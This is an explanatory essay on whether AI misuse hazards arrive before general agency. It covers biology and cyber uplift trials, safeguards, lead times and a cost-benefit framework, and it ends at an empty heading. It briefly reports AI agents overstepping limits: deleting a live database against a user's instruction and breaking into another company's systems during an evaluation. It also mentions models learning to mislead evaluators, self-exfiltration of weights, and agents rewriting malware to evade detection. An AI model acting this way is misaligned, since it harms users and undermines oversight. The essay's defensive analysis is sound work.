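# Which AI protections matter first if dangerous misuse arrives before general agents

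## What does it mean for misuse hazards to come before general agency?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to mass harm in two ways. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to help make a biological weapon or break into a power company. In misalignment, the system itself pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. These dangers call for partly different protections, and nobody can build every protection at once, so which ones to build first depends partly on which danger arrives first. Many people expect misuse to come first, because they think AI will be able to help an attacker before any system can pursue broad goals on its own.

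### The basic terms

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper uses that word very broadly, to cover a harmful bias left over from training as well as outright deception. The other two categories are mistakes, where the system did not know what its outputs would lead to, and structural risks, where many people and systems interact badly and no single one is at fault.

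Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. In July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes, an incident that appears in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). No attacker took part, so this was not misuse. Whether it was misalignment or a mistake depends on how the agent internally represented the instruction, which outsiders can rarely determine. A single case can also involve more than one category. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

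Alignment research aims to make AI systems, above all capable agents, reliably pursue the aims people intend. Misuse prevention starts from something narrower, a dangerous capability, which is an ability that could materially help someone cause mass harm, such as designing biological molecules or finding flaws in software. The important measure of such an ability is its uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI help than with the other resources they have. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers therefore compare people who have an AI system with people who have, for example, only the internet, and the uplift they find varies with the person. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that a specialist may gain mainly speed, while a scientist from a neighbouring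 field may gain a way into a subject they never studied.

General agency is harder to define. It is the ability to plan and act independently over long periods across most kinds of task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy, since it can work alone for hours but does just one task and isn't intelligent. What people usually call an AI agent is less capable than a general agent. Developers build one by connecting a general model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a place to run code, so that it can carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Many such agents already exist, and they are progressing toward general agency but have not reached it.

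Forecasts of AGI depend on how it is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of systems that can do "most economically valuable work", while other definitions require a system to pursue goals independently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that a system could meet the economic definition and still lack the autonomy that worries safety researchers. A predicted date for AGI therefore doesn't necessarily tell us when general agents will arrive.

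### Why AI ability is uneven

AI improves faster at some tasks than at others, which is a reason to expect some dangers before others. Researchers call its abilities "jagged", and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. In July 2025 models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Yet models of that period often miscounted the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task. Later models may not fail in these particular ways, but the unevenness has persisted. Sarma and colleagues cite a scheme by Dan Hendrycks and others that scores models on ten domains of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious deficits in long-term memory.

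Training data explains part of this. Models do best where they have seen the most examples, which is why one study found that they correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu (2026) proposes a more general explanation, that training concentrates optimization on some abilities and leaves little for others. This is one person's theory and has not yet been tested.

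The length of a task also matters. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors will finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real agents do sometimes recover, so this figure is only an illustration, but a model can give expert answers to single questions and still be a poor agent.

The best argument for expecting misuse first is that a malicious person who consults a model already has a goal, a body, patience and some ability to notice when things go wrong, so the model has to supply only what that person lacks. A system that escaped human control would have to supply everything itself. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities experts think this would take, including long-term planning, deception, evading oversight and copying itself to new machines, and stress that a system would need several of them working together in the real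 world.

However, the argument assumes that the human can fill the gaps, but in biology one of the largest gaps is laboratory skill, which a novice lacks too. Chan and colleagues conclude from the controlled studies so far that AI helps much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. So the case for misuse coming first is stronger for computer attacks, and for people with some scientific training, than for complete beginners attempting biological attacks.

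### General models and biological design tools

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the distinction between two kinds of AI that contribute to the biological hazard. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot. They might lower the barrier to misuse by helping more people gain abilities that already exist. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and propose new molecules. They might raise the ceiling of harm by letting skilled groups do something worse than was possible before. Together, the two could bring that higher ceiling within reach of more people. In 2023, Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative.

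Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a harmful request because the wording reveals something about the request's purpose. A design tool mostly takes in sequences and structures. Chan and colleagues explain that such a model doesn't represent intent, so it has no basis for refusing a request. Protection has to come from outside the model, through controls on who uses it, what data it is trained on and what happens to its output. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguard.

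AI has generated complete genomes for working viruses, but these viruses infect bacteria. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has taken an AI-designed human pathogen from design to laboratory confirmation. The same tools also help to develop vaccines and drugs, so blanket restrictions would hinder that work.

However, the line between the two sources is blurring. General-purpose agents can now operate specialised tools from plain-language instructions alone. One such system, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers plan and carry out gene-editing experiments successfully. This help is intended for beneficial work, but it also makes the need for expertise a weaker safeguard against biological misuse. Researchers have barely studied how much weaker.

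In cyber attacks, general models write code and look for flaws in it themselves, so there is no comparable division. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

### From intention to harm

Anyone who wants to use AI to cause mass harm has to complete a series of steps, and other people have a chance to intervene at each one. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a dangerous capability leads to harm. The table shows where the main safeguards fit among these steps, using the mitigations that Shah and colleagues describe and the division of duties that Chan and colleagues propose.

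| Step | Main safeguards | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a model | Customer verification, trusted access, security of model weights | AI developers, cloud companies |
| Getting help from it | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring of accounts | AI developers |
| Getting materials | Synthesis screening | DNA suppliers, makers of benchtop synthesisers |
| Acting | Human approval in automated laboratories; software repairs | Laboratories; owners of computer systems |
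| Being detected | Disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, incident response | Public-health and security agencies |

The attacker first needs a model. When someone opens an account, the company can use customer verification to check who they are and whether their purpose is legitimate. It can also offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that ordinary accounts do not have. An attacker might avoid these checks by stealing the model's weights, since whoever holds them can run and alter the model. An attacker doesn't need to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download it.

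Next, the attacker needs the model to help. Developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer anyway. Developers also use classifiers, separate models that read the exchange or the main model's internal activity and flag or block whatever looks dangerous. The company can then suspend the account. These protections work only while the model runs on machines that its developer controls. Somebody who downloads the weights and runs them at home bypasses the protections in the first two rows of the table.

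A biological attack takes more than advice from a model. Turning a digital design into a biological agent generally requires synthetic DNA, so Sandbrink identified the step from digital to physical as an especially effective place for a check. Synthesis screening means examining orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before shipping. It works whichever model the customer used, and even if they used none. A computer attack has no equivalent bottleneck because the code itself is the weapon, so the owners of potential targets have to repair flaws before an attacker finds them.

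The last two steps fall mostly to people who have never dealt with the attacker or the model, such as those working at hospitals, network operators and health agencies. They cannot stop someone from intending harm, but they can limit the damage by detecting an outbreak early or restoring a damaged system. Society's capacity to withstand, contain and recover from harm, whatever its source, is called resilience.

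Defence in depth means stacking imperfect safeguards, on the reasoning that an attacker has to get through every step while a defender needs to stop the attempt only once. It works less well when one event defeats several layers, as publishing a model does. Insiders at a laboratory or an AI company pose a similar problem because, as Chan and colleagues observe, they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring.

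### When there is no attacker

Harm from a misaligned agent does not start with a malicious person. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control, the extreme case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The system must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them against human control, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. A malicious instruction could create the propensity, but the more common worry is that training creates it by accident.

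In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training looked just like learning to collect coins. Training can also go wrong when the developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one study, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers any better.

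The measures at the top of the table seem to offer little protection against this kind of failure. An honest customer rightly passes verification, and there is no harmful request for the system to refuse. Shah and colleagues propose treating a possibly misaligned system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

Solving alignment would not eliminate the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. An agent that faithfully does what its user wants would also help users who want to cause harm.

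### How far the expected order has held

Sarma and colleagues write, "Dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition." They present this as a possibility and add that the assumption underlies the safety rules of several leading AI companies, which tie stricter protections to specific dangerous abilities rather than waiting for general intelligence. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND researchers checked it.

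The first half of the prediction has come true, at least in the companies' own judgement. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological or chemical weapons. These safeguards were precautions, not proof that the models were dangerous. In September 2026 OpenAI also rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability under its own rules. The World Internet Conference counts misuse among the most pressing present concerns and finds that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks, including loss of control, are still poorly understood.

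The second half, that capable agents would come later, looks weaker now. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, found that the best agents succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, and judged that current systems could not cause loss of control. By autumn 2026, the corresponding estimates from METR, a group that tests AI systems, had reached about 16 hours. METR calls estimates above that level highly uncertain. The estimates measure how long a human expert would need for the tasks, which mostly involve software, so they fall well short of demonstrating general agency. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cyber evaluation, without an outside attacker having sent them.

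Whether misuse "came first" therefore depends on how strong a claim one has in mind. Dangerous assistance did arrive before general agency, on any demanding definition of the latter. But there has been no long interval in which misuse was the only serious problem and alignment could wait. There was always reason to doubt that such an interval would come, because the tools that let an agent work through a long task unsupervised also let it do more of the work for an attacker.

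## Who gains dangerous ability from today's AI systems, and how much?

Researchers have tried to directly measure the help that AI companies guarded against as a precaution in 2025. Their results depend heavily on who is using the model and whether the work is done at a computer or in a laboratory. A safeguard that stops a student with no laboratory experience may do nothing to stop a trained virologist or an intelligence service.

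### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on the question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help rather than how well the companies' safeguards worked. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no biology instruction.

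Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The main result shows no benefit from AI, but it is weak evidence because only nine people finished in total. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

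The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might slightly hinder novices or more than double their chance of success, but a much larger effect is unlikely. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which means it deserves less weight than a planned one.

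Records of participants' work suggest where the models' help was limited. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group but got them right no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

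### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found something very different in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Access to several AI models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The percentage of correct answers rose to about three and a half times its original level.

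On the virology troubleshooting test that o3 had done so well on, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared. The comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as having ample time.

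Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while the assisted novices scored 25.3%. The novices apparently discarded good advice or failed to ask for it. An agent that does more of the work itself would waste less of the model's ability, so the novices' scores could understate how much later systems will help them.

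The only set of problems without a gain was a long virology design exercise, where the group without AI scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%). Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the step where AI would have helped most, finding the right literature. Some model refusals and a missing section in the instructions also make that result harder to interpret.

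Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication that the models' safeguards had hindered them. This figure comes from what participants happened to write about their experience, not from a test of the safeguards, but it does mean ordinary refusals in mid-2025 seldom hindered people asking about sensitive biology.

### Why the two studies can both be right

A test question only requires an answer, but laboratory work takes weeks and one mistake can ruin it. A novice may not know enough to notice when the model has made that mistake. Hong and colleagues point out that experts wrote most biology tests in technical language, and that an expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while a novice often can't do either. Their main measure also counted only complete success, so someone who got through most of the work with AI's help but failed at the end counted the same as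 someone who never started.

Neither study shows whether a novice could make a weapon. Zhang and colleagues did not ask anyone to put a correct answer into physical practice, and they call the step to the laboratory an urgent open question. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and its materials, so they did not test whether a novice could obtain them, and their participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Both studies used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, both because of the models' age and because they did not test models connected to specialised tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining agents with biological tools may create abilities that are not apparent in tests of either one alone.

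### Trained people and well-resourced groups

Much of the public evidence on more capable users comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its earlier studies were small. In one, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's studies found notable uplift and contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. But groups that small can reveal only large effects, and the participants only wrote plans.

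Later trials used trained biologists and harder virology. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's report about its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview, out of a perfect 1. Participants using the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Opus 4.6. These figures are second-hand, so the exact gap is uncertain. It is still plausible that the help is growing and that the average assisted plan contains errors that would probably defeat it.

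Anthropic uses such results to make two separate judgements. One is whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, records that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably reached this point and could save even experts substantial time. The other is whether a model can replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team needs to create a new weapon. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) that also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached this higher level. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and added that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that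 its smaller Sonnet 5 model gives only limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, so the danger does not grow with every release.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace a weapons team's rarest expertise. But the reviewers note that this conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it. They also think one automated test may have understated the model's ability, because they estimate that the human competitors had two to ten times more resources. Anthropic's cautious wording seems reasonable given such thin evidence, which does not establish how large the uplift is.

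### What scientists were actually asking for

Trials of what people can do with a model cannot show whether anyone dangerous is trying to do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries, biological agents and techniques.

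The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application. The proposed research, to be hosted by a military research institute, would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that resold Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later used other companies' more permissive models to answer requests that Claude would refuse.

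Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it with two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that their help was limited and largely clerical. In a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to write a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

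The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, in projects with largely medical aims, and the classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic says it designed the classifier that way, to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. The company concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a scientist's intent from technical requests, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

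These cases are weak evidence about how common misuse is, because Anthropic selected them for being notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The cases are better evidence that skilled people who work with dangerous pathogens want these models enough to disguise who they are. Some may only have wanted a good research assistant that scientists in their country are not allowed to buy.

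### Are materials and hands-on skill still the obstacle?

Sceptics argue that information was never the main thing keeping people from biological weapons. An attacker also has to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and acquire manual skills that scientists normally learn from one another over years. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this view. Participants did not have to obtain materials or equipment, and the researchers turned off the classifiers, but about 95% of the people with AI still failed to complete the central tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of that group would succeed, so people who worry about AI and biology may consistently overestimate how much AI helps.

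The same trial also offers some support for the opposing view. Five people completed the sequence with no AI and no teacher. More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend on skills that mentors pass on in person. Hands-on skill may therefore be less of a barrier to some tasks than specialists had assumed, even without AI. Zhang and colleagues argue that the need for specialised expertise was historically one of the most important barriers, and that AI is now lowering it.

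The stronger reply to the sceptics is that their argument applies mainly to novices. A virologist already has the manual skills, a laboratory and a supplier. In the bird flu case, Anthropic thought the research group probably had physical access to the virus. No large public trial has measured how much AI helps trained scientists with laboratory work.

Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group already had expertise and hardware. It test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. The physical difficulty of making a rocket work still stopped the group, at least that time, but AI shortened the wait before its next attempt.

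On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about complete novices using 2025 models. Their case is much weaker for people who already work in laboratories, and it may not hold for novices using agents that can plan, check and correct a protocol for them.

### Cyber attacks

The sceptics' main argument does not apply to computer attacks, which need no laboratory. An agent can also carry out the attack itself rather than advise a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. These rates are high given that failing a single step can end the attempt, but they do not show that either model would succeed against a well-defended company.

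Real attackers already work this way. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it suspected of working for a state had used Claude for largely autonomous espionage. By September 2026, the company wrote, every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was working the same way. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anyone can now download much of the software needed to run such agents.

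One of the groups was a Russian espionage operation that planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until nothing detected it. This reverses an advantage defenders used to have, when they could slow an attacker down by publishing a new way to recognise the attacker's tools. Elsewhere, a criminal broke into a software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting over 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours.

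Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier. But it had no comparison group and published its most striking cases, so nobody can estimate average uplift from them. They do show that uplift in cyber attacks now occurs outside the laboratory. None of the attacks used the company's Mythos or Fable models, so the cases also show what attackers could do without its strongest systems.

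### Which users each safeguard has to stop

Refusals and classifiers mainly have to stop novices, who need help with nearly every step and so will find it hard to avoid asking for something plainly dangerous. They can also push a scientist towards weaker models, as they did in the bird flu case, but they cannot determine whether a well-written grant application has a second purpose.

That leaves customer verification and trusted access as the protections against misuse by trained scientists. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who wants companies to restrict models with advanced biological abilities to trusted researchers and deny them to scientists in countries with weapons programmes. Any such check has to identify the person using the model. In two of Anthropic's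 five biological cases, the scientist got access through a reseller, so checking the account holder would have revealed little about the user.

Synthesis screening has to catch people who lack the biological material they need. It offers less protection against a laboratory that already has the pathogen.

States are the hardest users to stop, because they can hire experts, run their own models and try to steal the weights of better ones. One developer of military software in China was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Closing accounts can slow such users down, but keeping the most capable models from them depends on how well the weights are secured.

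Criminal hackers do not need skill, much money, or even their own account. Some of the hackers in Anthropic's report worked for about three weeks through access keys stolen from a legitimate customer, and verifying that customer could not have prevented this. Companies have to catch these attackers by monitoring account activity, and software repairs have to stop the ones the companies miss.

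## How can one tell which protection is most urgent?

Different attackers call for different safeguards, so anyone who wants protection against all of them has to decide which safeguard to start first. The choice depends on how long each safeguard takes to build as well as when each danger will arrive. Some safeguards take months to build and others take years, so work on a slow one may have to start before work on one that will be needed sooner.

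### Counting back from the hazard

Lead time is the time between starting work on a safeguard and having it in force. Subtracting it from the date when people expect the hazard gives the latest date on which they can safely start:

*latest safe starting date = expected date of the hazard − lead time*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 12 months AI systems will be able to give serious help with a biological attack. A classifier to block such help takes 6 months to build, a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders takes 30, and securing model weights against thieves working for a state takes 36.

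| Safeguard | Lead time | Latest safe start | Time without it if work starts today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 6 months | 6 months from now | None |
| Screening law | 30 months | 18 months ago | 18 months |
| Security against state thieves | 36 months | 24 months ago | 24 months |

People will need the classifier, the law and the security work on the same day. The classifier's developers could wait half a year without any loss of protection, but the law and the security work are already late.

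The law is worth pursuing even if it will be late, because the hazard will still be there after 12 months. Each further month of delay on the law adds a month without it, whereas a month's delay on the classifier does no harm yet. A developer might also shorten the unprotected period by holding back a model, which would delay the hazard only until somebody else releases a similar one. DNA suppliers might screen voluntarily until the law takes effect.

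RAND (2026), a research organisation, applied the same reasoning when it announced a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. It cautioned that some of them will take years to build, test and put into practice, so waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap. If-then commitments, in which a company promises a safeguard once its tests detect a dangerous ability, have the same weakness. They work only if the tests give enough warning to prepare the safeguard.

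### Why lead times are longer than they look

The technology may be the quickest part of a protection to build. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes tamper-evident records of how a design tool produced a sequence, which would help a DNA supplier judge whether the sequence had a safe purpose. The technical components are mature and already used in other fields. The larger obstacles are that nobody has the authority to run a shared system for them, requiring these records would burden some researchers much more than others, and few institutions could review the records and act on them. Berke and colleagues therefore want policymakers to design the governance before anyone invests further in the technology.

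A rule can also take effect before people know how to follow it. A US standard that starts on 13 October 2026 requires DNA suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that eleven days before the start date, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on applying the standard. Lead time should be measured to the point when suppliers can do the screening, which may be well after the official start date.

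### When nobody knows the date

The other half of the calculation is even less certain. The director of the RAND centre behind the nine measures concedes that nobody knows exactly how fast AI will advance in biology or who will try to exploit it first, and an expected date can hide this uncertainty.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hazard has a 20% chance of arriving in 12 months and an 80% chance of arriving in 48. The probability-weighted average is about 41 months, so the formula would let the 30-month screening law wait another 11 months. If the hazard then came early, the law would arrive 29 months after it. Starting today would reduce that gap to 18 months. For a severe hazard, it makes more sense to count back from an early but plausible date and accept that the work may finish long before anyone needs it.

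The hazard date also varies with the attacker and the type of attack. Trained scientists can use help that a novice could not use, so the safeguards against them may have an earlier deadline. For cyber attacks the date has already passed, since criminals and state services were using AI agents by 2026. Every cyber safeguard not yet in force is late by this measure, so the formula can no longer rank them. Their urgency then depends on how much harm each further month of delay allows.

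### What else makes a safeguard urgent

How urgent a protection is depends partly on how much harm the other layers would fail to prevent. A second classifier that catches the same requests as the first adds almost nothing, however quickly a company can build it. Urgency also depends on the attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, in its summary of the RAND report, explains that controls on materials and information may not work against a state programme, so the aim there is to make an attack look too costly or too likely to be traced.

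Urgency also depends on whether people can reverse a mistake. A company can adjust a classifier that blocks too much. But as Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, nobody can undo the release of a model's weights if severe misuse follows. Any decision about restricting an open-weight model is therefore due by the day of release, no matter when forecasters expect the danger to arrive.

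Safeguards also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, Sørensen (2026) writes that Anthropic's limits on biological work have frustrated many legitimate researchers, including hobbyists. This is one commentator's impression, and she does not measure how much work they lost. Burdens on suppliers can also weaken a safeguard. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works in the DNA synthesis industry, says that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally requires suppliers to turn customers away. A supplier that skips screening may win those customers, so he wants the law to bind everyone.

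Finally, some measures are useful even if the forecast is wrong. Disease surveillance would still detect natural outbreaks if no attack came, while a classifier trained to recognise requests about a few pathogens has little value if the attack involves a different one or never comes. This is a strong reason to start measures like surveillance early when the date and the attacker are both uncertain.

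Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*. They judged proposed biological safeguards by feasibility and likely impact and chose seven strategies, including filters for design tools, rewards for people who report safety flaws, and better disease surveillance. This is a reasonable way to decide what deserves effort, but it doesn't settle what to start first, because a highly feasible measure may also be the safest to delay.

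### When to restrict the capability itself

Restricting what an AI system can do, or who can use it, is often the quickest option for a developer, but it is also the one most likely to obstruct honest users. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a framework for deciding when such restrictions are justified. It divides the path to harm, called the Misuse Chain, into three stages. First an attacker acquires the necessary capabilities, then the misuse causes harm, and afterwards society responds, for instance by punishing the attacker. The capabilities include things other than AI, so screening DNA orders belongs to the first stage, along with refusals and customer verification.

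Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act at the later stages, when people know more about what is happening. The developer usually can't tell whether a question about the best way to break into a network comes from a criminal or from someone whose job is to protect it, but a person who sees an actual break-in can tell that it is misuse.

They call the underlying problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios:

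*Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)*

*Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)*

One sentence in the paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but the formula is consistent with the rest of the argument. Multiplying the ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. A result above 1 favours the restriction, before counting the cost of building it.

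Suppose a model receives a million legitimate requests and 10 from attackers, and each attack would do 50,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.5. A filter that blocks 80% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 80, assuming that everyone it blocks gives up. The product is 40, so the filter is well worth having even though it blocks 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 8 dangerous ones. But if blocked attackers nearly always find the same help elsewhere, so that blocking them prevents only 2% of the harm they would have done, the product falls to 0.8 and the filter does more harm than good.

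The difficulty is that nobody knows the real numbers for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the estimate of harm is a hundred times too high, so is the result. Anderljung and Hazell themselves list better estimates of the tradeoff as a task for future research. For now their three qualitative conditions are probably more useful than the formula. The case for restricting a capability is strongest when:

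- measures at the other stages do not work well enough;
- the potential harm is very large;
- the restriction can single out misuse and leave most legitimate use alone.

Anderljung and Hazell's examples show how the conditions can support different conclusions. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery model so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model listed over 40,000 within hours on a 2015 laptop, including some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A population is hard to protect once a chemical weapon has been released, so Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting such tools, with an approval process for researchers who need the dangerous outputs. They think controls on chemical ingredients and synthesis probably matter even more.

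Personalised phishing emails can look just like marketing emails, so a model that refused to write them would often refuse to write legitimate marketing too. Email systems can flag suspicious messages when they arrive, whether a person or a model wrote them, and the harm from any one message is limited. For phishing, Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective measures may come later in the chain of misuse, although they still see some use for logging suspicious requests.

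The framework does not account for time, which matters when safeguards take a long time to put in place. A later-stage measure that would be sufficient in three years is not sufficient today. This can justify temporarily restricting a capability that society could eventually live with. Such a restriction would make use of what Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the period before a new capability becomes widely available.

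### The arithmetic of layered defence

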